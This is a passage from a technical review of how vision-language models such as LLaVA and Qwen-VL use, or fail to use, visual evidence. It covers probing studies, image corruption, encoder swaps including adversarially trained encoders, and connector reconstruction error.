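Comparing average scores doesn't show whether the probe succeeded on the same images that the model got wrong. Veikherman and colleagues examined the errors themselves. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions such as "What is the color of the traffic light?" about 6,074 photographs of cluttered scenes, with more than 17 objects per image on average. Each question came with a list of permitted answers: 11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes.

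Their probe applies the logit lens to the image tokens that cover the object. For each token, it ranks the words in the model's vocabulary and calculates what fraction of the rival answers rank below the correct one. If the correct answer is "red" and it outranks nine of the ten other colours, the score is 0.9. The probe averages these scores over the object at each layer of the language model, and a logistic regression uses the averages to classify the attribute as present or absent. A second probe uses attention to check whether the model has located the object. Together, the two probes separated present attributes from absent ones with a score of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

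By this measure, 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's were utilisation failures. The theorem on imperfect probes gives lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0% for these shares.

Veikherman and colleagues then tested whether the models could use the evidence if they attended to it more. At every layer, they multiplied the attention weights from the question's words to the object's image tokens by about 7.4, then rescaled all the weights to sum to 1. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had detected evidence, compared with 12% of the others. The difference supports the probe's results, but most errors of both kinds remained. The procedure also made 4.7% of the correct answers wrong, and it requires someone to mark the object in advance.

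The estimates may also be too high because the probe requires the correct answer to have support, but not to outrank the wrong answer the model gave. If a table is yellow and most of its image tokens rank "brown" first and "yellow" second, "yellow" still scores about 0.9. The probe could then count the evidence as encoded even though the features favour the wrong colour.

Colour and material are also relatively easy to encode, because a small patch of an object is often enough to identify them. Shape depends on the outline, and the probe was less accurate on it. The experiment did not cover counting or spatial relations, so its percentages can't serve as a general rate for multimodal models.

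### When the answers beat the probe

On spatial questions, Chandhok and colleagues found the reverse of their other results. The encoder probe for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 chose correctly between left, right, above and below 50.5% of the time, but the model's written answers were correct 74.0% of the time. They conclude that the encoder loses spatial information and that later training makes up for some of the loss. About 35% of LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning examples involve spatial arrangement, compared with 0.2% of the examples in LAION-2B, a dataset for training CLIP-type encoders. LLaVA-NeXT, with about 26% of its fine-tuning examples involving spatial arrangement, answered 37.6% of the questions correctly.

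Training may well explain why the two models differ, but a language model can't learn from it where the dog is in a new picture. The four arrangements were equally common in the scenes, and Vicuna scored 25.6% without an image, which is about chance. The larger LLaVA-1.5 scored 74.0%, so it must have obtained the arrangement from the encoder's features. By the data processing inequality, those features contained more spatial information than the probe extracted.

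The probe had less information than the language model, which receives the patch vectors separately and in order. The probe received only their average, which stays the same if two vectors swap places, so it could use an object's position only to the extent that the vectors themselves contained it.

The probe also had no access to the question. If the dog is to the left of the cat, the correct answer is "left" when the question asks where the dog is relative to the cat, and "right" when it asks where the cat is relative to the dog. If the order of the objects varied between questions, a probe that received only the image could learn whether the objects were side by side or one above the other, but it would then have to guess between two answers and would be correct about half the time. The encoder probes for all seven models scored between 47.0% and 50.5%, which is consistent with this explanation.

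These results are therefore only weak evidence that the encoder is at fault, though they don't rule it out. A quarter of the larger LLaVA-1.5's answers were still wrong, and the probe results don't explain why. A fairer test would give the probe all the patch vectors and the names of the two objects, following Pimentel and colleagues' proposal to match a probe to the component that normally reads the vectors. The average-based probes are more convincing where they succeed, as with the dog breeds, because their input is poorer than the language model's.

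### Whether a trained probe is a fair comparison

A probe learns from labelled examples of the exact task, while the multimodal model has to answer without that training. The probe for overlapping circles had 8,880 training drawings. Its high score shows that the distinction can be learned from the features, but it doesn't show that the language model can already use those features.

The probe's accuracy depended on its training examples. When Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained it on circles that nearly touched or barely overlapped, it was also perfect on circles that were clearly apart or clearly overlapping. When they trained it only on those easier cases, it did poorly on the close ones. A multimodal model may fail for the same reason if its training included few nearly touching shapes.

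Chandhok and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that their probes had learned the tasks from the training data. When they trained probes on randomly shuffled labels, accuracy on dog breeds fell to 4.7%. But shuffled labels have no connection with new images, so any probe trained on them would score at chance. The check can reveal errors such as test images leaking into the training set. It does not remove the advantage a probe gains from correctly labelled examples.

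Veikherman and colleagues' probe could also learn the labelling conventions. To shorten the lists of answers, they merged detailed labels, so that octagonal and diamond-shaped objects count as "triangular" and off-white ones as "gray". A model that calls a stop sign "round" gets no credit, and if the probe has learned to link octagons with "triangular", the disagreement looks like a utilisation failure. But the probe also performed well on colours, materials and shapes left out of its training, so it must draw partly on associations that the multimodal model already had.

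The objection applies less to the direct readouts of Fu and colleagues, since most of them involve no training, though choosing a formula suited to each task is still a form of preparation. The researchers also tried training the multimodal models. Adding up to ten trainable vectors to the prompt and fitting them on 1,000 examples brought only small gains. Fine-tuning one part at a time on 5,000 examples, with the same number of adjustable parameters each time, worked better. On most tasks, tuning the language model helped more than tuning any other part.

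Tuning the language model also weakened its preference for particular answer letters. On the point-matching task with changes of light or viewpoint, Fu and colleagues measured the distance between the model's distribution of answer letters and the correct one, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The distance fell from 0.494 to 0.121 when they tuned the language model, and was 0.500 when they tuned the encoder instead.

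The objection therefore changes the diagnosis more than it refutes it. An error is still a utilisation failure if the features contain evidence that the language model never learned to use. But the language model may be capable of learning to use it, and training on more examples of dog breeds or touching circles could help more than replacing the vision encoder or the language model.

### Why the figures do not carry over to degraded images

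Utilisation failures could remain the majority even if the encoder were responsible for every error that blur adds. Suppose LLaVA-1.6 answers 1,000 questions about sharp photographs. At the measured rates, it makes 392 errors, about 331 of which are utilisation failures. Now suppose that blur causes another 108 errors, all because the encoder loses the evidence, and leaves the original errors unchanged. Utilisation failures would still make up about 66% of the 500 errors. To explain the effect of blur, researchers have to look at the questions that a model answers correctly on the sharp image but wrongly on the blurred one.

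Degradation can also remove evidence that the model encoded but didn't use on the clean image. When Veikherman and colleagues added noise to the queried objects at 90% strength, their probe detected the evidence in only 10.4% of LLaVA's original errors, and the model's overall error rate rose to 74.7%. Too little of the object remains at that strength to blame the encoder, but the clean-image estimate of 84.4% no longer applies.

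The comparison between probes and answers may also change when images are degraded. On clean photographs of common objects, Chandhok and colleagues' encoder probes were more accurate than the written answers of every text-producing model tested, but corrupting the photographs reduced the probes' accuracy more than that of the answers.

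## What can still be read from the encoder when the image is degraded

### Object recognition on corrupted photographs

Chandhok and colleagues added noise, blur and snow to photographs from Pascal VOC, a standard dataset of common objects. They chose seven kinds of damage that multimodal models handle worse than most. As on clean images, they compared linear probes before and after the connector with the model's written answers when it had to pick the central object from a list.

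| Model | Probe on the encoder | Probe after the connector | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 98.0 → 95.2 (−2.8) | 99.0 → 95.4 (−3.6) | 38.0 → 38.2 (+0.2) |
| InstructBLIP | 98.0 → 95.3 (−2.7) | 98.6 → 95.9 (−2.7) | 70.0 → 69.5 (−0.5) |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.8 → 90.8 (−6.0) | 95.8 → 89.3 (−6.5) | 90.2 → 87.4 (−2.8) |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 97.3 → 89.7 (−7.6) | 96.6 → 88.2 (−8.4) | 94.1 → 87.3 (−6.8) |

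In every model, corruption hurt the answers less than it hurt the encoder probe. Chandhok and colleagues think the answers only appear robust, because much of the visual information never reached them even when the image was clean, so losing it makes little difference. This would explain the smaller loss without the language model making up for any of the damage. The clearest case is BLIP-2, which names only 38% of the objects in clean photographs and almost the same share in corrupted ones.

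If they are right, the models that make least use of the encoder's evidence should look the most robust, and they do. The loss in the answers is about 19% of the loss at the encoder for InstructBLIP, 47% for LLaVA-1.5 and 89% for LLaVA-NeXT, and the models rank in the same order by accuracy on clean photographs. But the pattern covers only four models, and it doesn't fit the size of every loss. On clean photographs, LLaVA-1.5 answers correctly 93.2% as often as its encoder probe does. If that ratio held on corrupted photographs, a loss of 6.0 points at the encoder would lower the accuracy of the answers by 5.6 points, twice the actual loss. For LLaVA-NeXT, the same calculation gives 7.4 points, close to the observed 6.8.

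The explanation therefore leaves most of LLaVA-1.5's apparent robustness unexplained. For LLaVA-NeXT there was little to explain, because its answers were hardly more robust than its encoder probe. The photographs that the probe gets wrong once noise is added may be difficult ones that LLaVA-1.5 already got wrong without noise. Alternatively, the language model may use evidence in the noisy image tokens that the probe misses. Average scores can't distinguish between these possibilities.

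The answers are not robust to every kind of change either. In another experiment, Chandhok and colleagues reduced the object in COCO photographs to a silhouette and kept the background. LLaVA-NeXT's encoder probe fell by 13.8 points and its answers by 26.4, while InstructBLIP's fell by 8.2 and 18.3 points. These large drops in the answers count against the idea that answers look robust whenever they carry little visual information.

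The connector added little to the loss at the encoder on Pascal VOC, at most 0.8 points, although Chandhok and colleagues describe its output as the least robust stage.

### How CLIP's features change as severity increases

A probe's accuracy can fall because the evidence is lost, or because degradation has shifted the features away from the examples the probe was trained on. Research on CLIP used alone, as a classifier that matches images with short descriptions, helps explain the second possibility.

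*BATCLIP* (2024) reports that CLIP's accuracy drops noticeably at severity 1 for most kinds of corruption and falls to an average of only 24.5% on ImageNet-C at severity 5. *Uniformity First* (2025) found that simple prompting techniques, including descriptions that mention the corruption, did not recover the lost accuracy.

Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, measured how image damage changes the features from CLIP, which represents each image as a single vector of length 1. They computed how far the average vector of each class lies from the average of all classes (the between-class variance), and how far individual images lie from the average of their own class (the within-class variance). Both shrank as severity increased, for all 15 kinds of damage, so the vectors of damaged images become more alike whether or not the images show the same thing. Across 76 combinations of damage and severity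 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of very small photographs, between-class variance had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy. Greater severity lowers both between-class variance and accuracy, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that one causes the other.

Their explanation is that the encoder represents the damage along with the content. In a simplified model with two classes, the between-class variance approaches

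V = ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + d + s²(‖δ‖² + n))

Here μ is the evidence that separates the classes, d is the number of features unrelated to the class, and s is the severity. The vector δ is a shift that all images with the same damage share, and n is the number of features that the damage fills with random noise.

The severity appears only in the denominator. If ‖μ‖² = 10, d = 30, ‖δ‖² = 40 and n = 20, then V is 0.25 on clean images, 0.10 at s = 1 and 0.036 at s = 2. The class evidence is as strong as before, but it makes up a smaller share of a fixed-length vector.

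Subtracting the shared shift would undo much of the harm if real features behaved like this. But Bao and colleagues assume that the evidence for an image's class survives degradation, and heavy blur removes some of that evidence from the pixels. Their model also represents each image as one vector, while a multimodal model receives hundreds.

### A probe for the type of scene

Piórczyński and colleagues tested whether a correction for the shared shift works inside multimodal models. They averaged the connector's output over all the image tokens of each RealWorldQA photograph and trained a linear probe, using only clean photographs, to recognise five types of scene: residential street, open road, night drive, handheld photo and urban intersection. The probe's accuracy, averaged over three models, was 94.5% on new clean photographs and 57.6% on photographs with severity-5 damage. Always choosing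 the most common type would score 30.4% on the damaged photographs.

They then adjusted each feature x of the corrupted photographs so that its mean m and standard deviation s matched their values on clean photographs:

x′ = m_clean + (s_clean / s_corrupted)(x − m_corrupted)

The adjustment uses no labels and is the same for every photograph with a given kind of damage. It raised the probe's accuracy to 84.0%, recovering about 72% of the accuracy lost to the damage. It recovered the most on noise (82%) and the least on motion blur (36%).

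This correction can't have added any information about a photograph. It rescales and shifts each feature by fixed amounts, so a linear probe applied after it is equivalent to one with different weights applied to the uncorrected features. For each kind of damage, some linear probe could therefore have reached the corrected accuracy without the correction. In the terms of Xu and colleagues, the information usable by linear classifiers had fallen much less than one would infer from the 57.6% score. Most of the drop came from applying weights learned on clean photographs to features that the damage had shifted.

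The same problem may affect the Pascal VOC results. Chandhok and colleagues don't mention retraining their probes on corrupted photographs. If they trained them only on clean ones, their table overstates how much evidence the encoder loses, and the robustness of LLaVA-1.5's answers may be less surprising than it looked.

### Why the correction does not help the answers

Piórczyński and colleagues applied a correction of the same form to every image token, but accuracy on RealWorldQA hardly changed. It moved by −0.2 points for InternVL3-2B, +0.3 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 0.0 for Ovis2-4B. Image degradation had lowered these models' accuracy by 8 to 12 points.

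To find out why, the researchers measured how the damage changes each token. Let δ_it be the change in token t of image i, the difference between its corrupted and clean vectors. It can be written as a sum of four parts:

δ_it = μ + (μ_t − μ) + (m_i − μ) + r_it

The first part, μ, is the average change over all tokens and images. The average at position t across images is μ_t, and the average over the tokens of image i is m_i. The remainder, r_it, varies from token to token within an image. For N images with T tokens each, the squared lengths add up exactly:

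Σ‖δ_it‖² = NT‖μ‖² + N Σ‖μ_t − μ‖² + T Σ‖m_i − μ‖² + Σ‖r_it‖²

A correction that is the same everywhere can remove only the first term, the shared part of the change. A correction that depends on the token's position can also remove the second, but removing the third, the remainder, requires a separate correction for each image. In all three models, the remainder made up the large majority of the change at every layer the researchers examined. The shared part was modest in the first layers and almost disappeared deeper in the encoder.

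Averaging reverses this picture. Take a hypothetical case with two images, four tokens each, and a single feature that the damage changes as follows:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | +3 | −1 | +5 | −3 | +1 |
| Image B | −2 | +4 | −1 | +3 | +1 |

The damage raises each image's average by 1, so subtracting 1 from every token restores both averages. But this lowers the sum of the squared changes in the individual tokens only from 74 to 66, or by 11%.

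The effect is much stronger in a real model. At the image size used in this experiment, Qwen2.5-VL produces 1,024 image tokens. Averaging them would shrink the typical size of independent damage by a factor of √1,024, or 32, but would not shrink a change shared by all the tokens. The shared part therefore made up most of the change in the averaged features at almost every layer.

The language model receives the tokens separately, each with its own damage. Its attention can average over many tokens, which may keep answers about a whole scene accurate, but a question about one distant sign depends on a few of them.

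The kinds of damage that did respond to correction fit this account. When Piórczyński and colleagues corrected several layers of the encoder as well as the connector, scores on images with reduced contrast, which affects the whole image smoothly, rose by 5.7 points on average. In InternVL3-2B and Ovis2-4B, the correction recovered more than half of the loss from contrast changes. Scores on images with JPEG compression, whose effects are local, fell by 1.1 points.

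A more flexible correction, a small neural network trained on pairs of corrupted and clean tokens from 500 photographs, did only slightly better. On the other 265 photographs, it recovered at most 0.5 of the 5.8 points lost for InternVL3-2B, 3.3 of 15.2 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 2.5 of 10.7 for Ovis2-4B. The network processed each token separately, so this result doesn't rule out repairs that use the rest of the image. A linear regression on the same pairs lowered accuracy at most layers. Regression predicts the average of all the clean tokens that could have produced a given corrupted one, so it loses any detail it can't predict. Replacing each corrupted token with its own clean version does recover the answers, but that requires the original photograph.

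Piórczyński and colleagues write that their two measurements differ only in what the correction acts on and what reads the result, but the tasks also differ. The probe had to recognise one of five types of scene, while the multimodal models answered 765 varied questions about what the photographs showed. Token-specific damage is a plausible explanation for the contrast, but part of the contrast may arise because scene type is easier to preserve. Asking the multimodal models to name the scene type, with and without the correction, would help separate the two explanations.

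### Gist and detail

The type of scene is part of an image's gist, or general content. Small text, the number of cyclists and the direction of an arrow are details. A photograph can lose nearly all such details and still be recognisable as a night drive.

The scene labels were also unusually well suited to the probe. RealWorldQA has no scene labels, so Piórczyński and colleagues grouped the averaged clean features into five clusters and named each one after looking at a few of its images. The clusters therefore follow the largest differences in the same features that the probe reads. The researchers acknowledge that this inflates the accuracy figures, though they expect the fall and recovery to be real. A score of 84.0% on these labels is little evidence of whether the features still show how many people are crossing the road.

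Averaging image tokens can hide details even in clean images. In *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026), a multimodal model named some concepts correctly at least 93% of the time, while three methods of reading its averaged image tokens reached at most 67%. Some of these concepts were parts of a person, such as the skin, hair or face, which cover only a few tokens. A probe on averaged features could therefore miss surviving evidence about a small object, just as it can overlook damage to that evidence.

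Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) found in *When MLLMs Meet Compression Distortion* that compression affects gist and detail differently: scene understanding and the reading of large text held up fairly well, but counting suffered badly. They compared the vectors of original and compressed images at each layer of CLIP. The similarity declined slowly through the early and middle layers, dropped sharply at the start of the deep ones, and partly recovered towards the end. They suggest that the encoder first extracts local details and then combines them into objects and scenes, so small errors in the details would disrupt that combination, while the most general features would survive.

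That account fits the results on counting, but high similarity in the last layers doesn't show that the vectors still encode the count. Two photographs of strawberries can have very similar vectors but contain different numbers of strawberries.

Some details disappear faster than others as images degrade. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that, like Qwen3-VL, feed visual features into several layers of the language model. It measured retained ability, which is accuracy above chance on degraded images divided by accuracy above chance on clean ones. The table gives the median across models at three levels of degradation.

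| Task | Measure of damage | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a colour | Share of colour intensity kept | 0.2: 87% | 0.1: 58% | 0.05: 29% |
| Judging stripes | Blur relative to the stripe spacing | 0.37: 87% | 0.40: 48% | 0.43: 2% |
| Relative position of dots | Blur relative to their separation | 0.1: 73% | 0.2: 46% | 0.3: 18% |
| Reading text | Equivalent font size | 4: 80% | 3: 43% | 2.5: 23% |

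The models lost the ability to judge stripes over a very small increase in blur, whereas their colour naming declined gradually. A single probe at one severity could therefore make the encoder look almost intact or almost useless, depending on the task. These scores come from the models' answers, so they show when an ability disappears but not which component lost it. In the same experiment, the models kept 62% of their ability to name attributes of things in ordinary photographs when the long side was only 10 pixels, but this figure includes correct guesses because the calculation sets chance at zero for open questions.

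An encoder can also represent a detail that the image doesn't contain. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) converted photographs of 708 kinds of object to greyscale and evened out their brightness. They trained linear probes to predict each object's typical colour, such as yellow for a banana. Across five encoders, the best probes were 40% to 44% accurate on kinds of object left out of training, compared with 14% for always choosing the most common colour.

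To check that no real colour remained, Chen and colleagues also turned pictures of unusually coloured objects grey. The probes still predicted the objects' typical colour well above the baseline, but had almost no success predicting the picture's original colour. Their predictions came from what the encoder had learned about objects of that kind.

This makes a successful probe on a degraded image harder to interpret. If a blurred shape is still recognisable as a banana, a probe for colour can succeed even though the pixels no longer show any yellow. A plausible guess may therefore come from associations the encoder has learned rather than from the language model.

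Chen and colleagues also found misleading probe failures. In the multimodal model mPLUG-Owl, a linear probe on the encoder's output did poorly at identifying objects in greyscale photographs. A linear probe on the connector's output did much better, because the connector had put the evidence into a more usable form.

### Detecting that an image was altered

Some probes on damaged images test for the damage instead of the content. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of an image that a question was about and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was below 0.05 for 40% to 97% of questions, depending on the model and the benchmark.

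Zhang then trained linear probes on the encoders of six models to tell blurred images from the originals, using 83 images on which Qwen3-VL had shown this lack of sensitivity. The probes were 72% to 79% accurate, but the models' most likely next word changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. Zhang concludes that the encoders carry the information and that the failure occurs between the encoder and the output.

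The probes show that the encoders register the blur, but not that they retain the information needed to answer the question. Suppose the question is whether there is a spoon on the table. If the blur has removed the evidence of the spoon from the encoder's features, the encoder has failed, but a probe can still score well by detecting that part of the table has lost its sharp edges.

Encoders are known to represent how an image was captured and processed. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, found that JPEG compression and even the camera model influence which images an encoder represents as similar. Multimodal models may have difficulty reporting this kind of information. In *Investigate the Low-level Visual Perception in Vision-Language based Image Quality Assessment* (2025), certain models built to judge image quality identified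 the type of distortion only 9.05% of the time. This is a failure to use or preserve visual information, but the information concerns the image's quality rather than its content.

The size of the gap is also easy to misread. Zhang subtracts the share of changed answers from the probe's accuracy and reports a gap of 0.66 to 0.71. But a probe that guesses is right half the time, so even a probe that had learned nothing would give a gap of 0.39 to 0.48 with these models. The gap is harder still to interpret because Zhang selected images on which Qwen3-VL's output had barely moved. On images where that output had moved more, the probes detected the blur 86% to 91% of the time. The blur therefore had a less detectable effect on the encoders for the images on which the answers stayed the same.

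An unchanged answer can also be the right one. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), accuracy on yes-or-no questions about objects fell from 92.7% to 56.8% under the strongest blur, but accuracy was still 93.3% on the questions whose answers never changed at any level of blur. Zhang's results were similar for Qwen3-VL on MMVP, a benchmark of basic visual distinctions. The model got 15% of the questions wrong where it was least sensitive to the blur and 25% where it was most sensitive.

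Some of the blurred regions may not have mattered to the question. POPE, one of Zhang's benchmarks, asks about absent objects as well as present ones, and when the object is absent, there is no correct region to blur. Yet the software that located the regions failed to find one on fewer than 3% of POPE images, so it must often have selected something else. A model that still answers "no" after such a blur is correct.

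In none of these experiments did researchers train a probe on the answers to the questions at several levels of degradation. For the photograph of the two cyclists, they would need to give the probe all the image tokens and train it to count riders in other photographs with the same amount of blur. They could then compare its counts with the model's answers at each level. If the probe still counted two riders after the model had switched to "one", and stopped doing so when the second rider was painted over, the encoder would have preserved the evidence of the second rider.

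## Exchanging encoders, connectors and language models

To test how each part of a multimodal model affects its answers, researchers replace one part, keep the others, and compare how much accuracy each version loses when the images are degraded. This tests the answers themselves, whereas probes can't show whether the answers depend on the information in the model's features. If a new encoder halves the drop in accuracy and a new language model hardly changes it, the original encoder is probably responsible for more of the drop. But the parts adapt to each other during training, so researchers can rarely change one part alone.

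### Dividing the credit between two parts

Suppose researchers build four models by pairing each of two encoders with each of two language models, then measure how many points of accuracy each model loses when the images are blurred. The figures here are invented.

| | Language model 1 | Language model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder 1 | 12 | 9 |
| Encoder 2 | 6 | 5 |

Replacing both the encoder and the language model reduces the loss from 12 points to 5, but each part's share of that 7-point gain depends on which one researchers replace first. If they start with the encoder, the loss falls to 6, and the new language model then brings it down to 5, so the encoder gets credit for 6 points and the language model for 1. If they start with the language model, the loss falls to 9 and then to 5, so the language model gets 3 points and the encoder 4. The average over both orders, called the Shapley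 value, credits the encoder with 5 points and the language model with 2.

The order matters because the two improvements overlap. The new encoder reduces the loss by 6 points with language model 1 but only 4 with language model 2, presumably because the better language model already gets some of the same questions right. The overlap is 12 − 6 − 9 + 5 = 2 points. Researchers who test only three of the four combinations can't calculate this overlap. They would add the separate gains of 6 and 3 points and expect a final loss of 3 points instead of 5.

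The calculation explains only the difference between the parts tested, not the 5 points that the best combination still loses. If encoder 2 were nearly a copy of encoder 1, the calculation would attribute almost nothing to the encoder, however much evidence both encoders lost.

With real models, researchers also have to decide what to retrain. A language model learns to use one encoder's features, so a new encoder may do badly only because its features are unfamiliar. Retraining the connector and the language model for the new encoder avoids this, but then all three parts have changed.

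### Encoders hardened against attacks

*Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) compared five vision encoders in LLaVA-1.5, each with the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna as the language model. Four of the encoders had gone through adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that an algorithm has altered to make it fail. The study focused mainly on adversarial attacks but also tested the models on the 15 kinds of ordinary image damage in ImageNet-C.

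FARE and Sim-CLIP are versions of CLIP with a short extra round of adversarial training on ImageNet. This training kept their features close to the original CLIP's, so that they could replace it in an existing LLaVA without further training. ViT-H and ViT-G are larger, with 632 million and 1 billion parameters compared with CLIP's 304 million, and were trained adversarially on web-scale data. For these two, Malik and colleagues trained a new connector on image-text pairs, then trained the connector and Vicuna together on examples of instructions and answers.

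The table shows the percentage by which each model's CIDEr score fell between severity 1 and severity 5 on COCO photographs. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people.

| Damage | CLIP | FARE | Sim-CLIP | ViT-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 13.6 | 50.2 | 47.7 | 25.4 |
| Frost | 17.9 | 57.6 | 52.5 | 30.9 |
| Fog | 14.5 | 84.3 | 82.0 | 56.7 |
| Brightness | 3.9 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 7.2 |
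| Defocus blur | 26.6 | 61.4 | 59.7 | 45.9 |
| Glass blur | 58.9 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 48.6 |
| Motion blur | 21.6 | 61.4 | 58.7 | 39.6 |
| Zoom blur | 34.3 | 58.6 | 55.9 | 45.0 |
| Contrast | 31.2 | 94.0 | 95.7 | 95.7 |
| Elastic distortion | 33.6 | 32.6 | 31.2 | 25.4 |
| Pixelation | 7.6 | 14.2 | 13.0 | 8.7 |
| JPEG | 10.7 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 33.9 | 55.7 | 49.1 | 27.9 |
| Shot noise | 27.9 | 53.3 | 50.4 | 28.1 |
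| Impulse noise | 28.7 | 53.0 | 46.6 | 25.7 |
| Mean | 24.3 | 51.6 | 49.0 | 34.2 |

FARE replaces the original CLIP encoder in an existing LLaVA, leaving the connector and language model unchanged. With FARE, the model lost more than half its score on 11 of the 15 kinds of damage, including snow, fog and every type of blur and noise. Its average loss was about twice that of the model with the original CLIP. Because only the encoder changed, the extra loss must come from the features it produces.

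Two explanations remain. FARE may lose more of the evidence in a snowy photograph, or it may keep the evidence in a form that this language model wasn't trained to use. FARE's training kept its features close to CLIP's on the training images, but the two encoders may diverge on snow. Swapping encoders without retraining can't separate these explanations, and a probe trained on clean images has the same limitation because it can't distinguish lost evidence from shifted features.

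The results for contrast suggest that unfamiliar features are not the whole explanation. The model with ViT-G lost 95.7% of its score, as much as the model with Sim-CLIP, although its connector and language model had been trained for ViT-G's features. All three encoders had adversarial training, which could be the cause. The attacks changed each colour value by at most 4 levels out of 255, so the encoders may have learned to ignore differences that small. If a contrast change shrinks every difference to a twentieth, an edge of 80 levels becomes one of 4. Fog also reduces contrast, and all three models did badly on it.

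Malik and colleagues write that CLIP performs best on all 15 kinds of damage, but by their own measure of relative loss, ViT-G did better on five of them: glass blur, elastic distortion, JPEG compression and two kinds of noise.

The choice of encoder mattered less when the models answered questions instead of writing captions. On VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs, the mean losses were 12.7% with CLIP, 18.3% with FARE and 14.3% with ViT-G. On OK-VQA, where the questions also require outside knowledge, they were 12.5%, 19.1% and 15.4%. A model can guess some of these answers without seeing the image, and damage to the image can't remove that part of its score, so how large the effect of swapping encoders seems depends on the task.

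The figures also leave out any loss between clean images and severity 1. Suppose a model scores 110 on clean images, 70 at severity 1 and 60 at severity 5. The table would show a loss of 14%, although the model had lost 45% of its clean score. CLIP's accuracy as a classifier already drops noticeably at severity 1, so the omitted loss could be substantial.

The models also differ on clean images. The model with CLIP scored 126.5 on COCO photographs, and the model with ViT-G scored 110.4. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in images, they scored 44.1% and 24.3%. ViT-G seems so resistant to JPEG compression possibly because it captures little fine detail even from clean photographs, and so is less affected when compression removes that detail.

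### Matching size and clean accuracy

A later study, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026), removed several of these differences. It added AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder with the same architecture and size as the original CLIP but trained adversarially on web-scale image-text pairs. For each encoder they integrated this way, the researchers kept the encoder frozen by default, trained the connector, and adapted Vicuna with LoRA, a method that trains small matrices added to a network's existing weights.

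FARE and Sim-CLIP were also originally trained on smaller images (224 × 224 pixels) than LLaVA-1.5 usually uses (336 × 336). Malik, Naseer and Khan write that they retrained both encoders at the higher resolution to remove this difference. FARE's scores differ from those in *Robust-LLaVA*, but Sim-CLIP's are the same to two decimal places, so resolution may be matched only for FARE.

On clean COCO photographs, the model with AdvXLCLIP-L scored 120.3 and the model with CLIP scored 121.3. Under the strongest attack, they scored 53.1 and 1.6. Size and clean accuracy can't explain a gap that large. The encoders were originally trained on different data, but the swap is meant to test differences between encoders, including this one.

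However, resistance to attacks doesn't guarantee resistance to ordinary damage. In *Robust-LLaVA*, the model with FARE scored 35.1 on COCO under an attack that reduced the model with CLIP to 3.6, but it lost about twice as much performance as the CLIP model to snow, blur and other ordinary damage. The well-matched comparison therefore can't replace a comparison on degraded photographs.

### Connectors

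Connectors differ in how much they compress the encoder's output. LLaVA-1.5's two-layer connector, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), keeps all 576 vectors. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP use a Q-Former, a small transformer with a fixed set of trained query vectors. Each query combines information from all the encoder's vectors into one vector, and the language model receives only these combined vectors, 32 in BLIP-2.

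These designs could respond differently to damage. Piórczyński and colleagues found that most of the damage varies from token to token, so a connector that combines many patches could average some of it out. But blending the patches might also erase a distant sign or the gap between two cyclists.

The available comparison doesn't show a clear advantage for either connector design. In the corruption results of Chandhok and colleagues, the connector added little to the loss in both the two Q-Former models and the two LLaVA models, but those models also have different encoders and language models. A proper swap would require training an MLP and a Q-Former between the same encoder and language model, then testing both on degraded images, which none of the studies described here does.

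Li and colleagues, whose bird-retrieval results appeared earlier, also tried to measure directly what a connector loses. For each of three models, they trained a network f to reconstruct the encoder's vectors from the connector's output. If ψ(x) is the encoder's output for image x and C is the connector, the error for patch (i, j) is

‖ψ(x)ᵢⱼ − f(C(ψ(x)))ᵢⱼ‖²

A large error means that the network could not recover that patch's original features.

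| Model | Connector | Vectors before and after | Mean error on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | MLP | 576 → 576 | 0.087 |
| Idefics2 | Perceiver resampler, similar to a Q-Former | 576 → 64 | 0.796 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | MLP that merges four neighbouring patches | 576 → 144 | 1.069 |

The connectors that compress the image seem to lose about ten times as much information as LLaVA's. But the reconstruction networks also differed. LLaVA's was a three-layer MLP, while the other two were 16-layer transformers. When Li and colleagues tried a transformer on LLaVA's connector, the mean error on one set of photographs rose from 0.050 to 0.237. The connector was the same, so the increase came entirely from changing the reconstruction network.

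Qwen2.5-VL's error of 1.069 is suspicious for another reason. Li and colleagues rescaled the features by their mean and standard deviation. If the errors are averages over these rescaled features, a network that always predicted the mean would have a slightly lower error, about 1. In that case, the reconstruction network learned nothing useful, and its error doesn't measure what the connector lost. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate loss in the connector from the limits of the reconstruction network.

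Comparing images within one model avoids differences between networks. LLaVA's caption score was 74.0 on the quarter of COCO images with the highest reconstruction error and 87.0 on the quarter with the lowest. For Idefics2 the scores were 40.8 and 66.1, while Qwen2.5-VL showed little difference. Across individual images, reconstruction error was only weakly related to caption score, with rank correlations of −0.08 for LLaVA and −0.21 for Idefics2.

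The team also used VizWiz photographs, which blind and low-vision people had taken to ask questions about their surroundings. Each photograph comes with an outline of the region that contains the answer. LLaVA's accuracy was lower when the error inside that region was larger, and higher when the error elsewhere was larger. For one photograph, LLaVA answered "18" to the question "What is the fifth number?" The correct digit was 8, and patches covering it were among the ten with the highest error.

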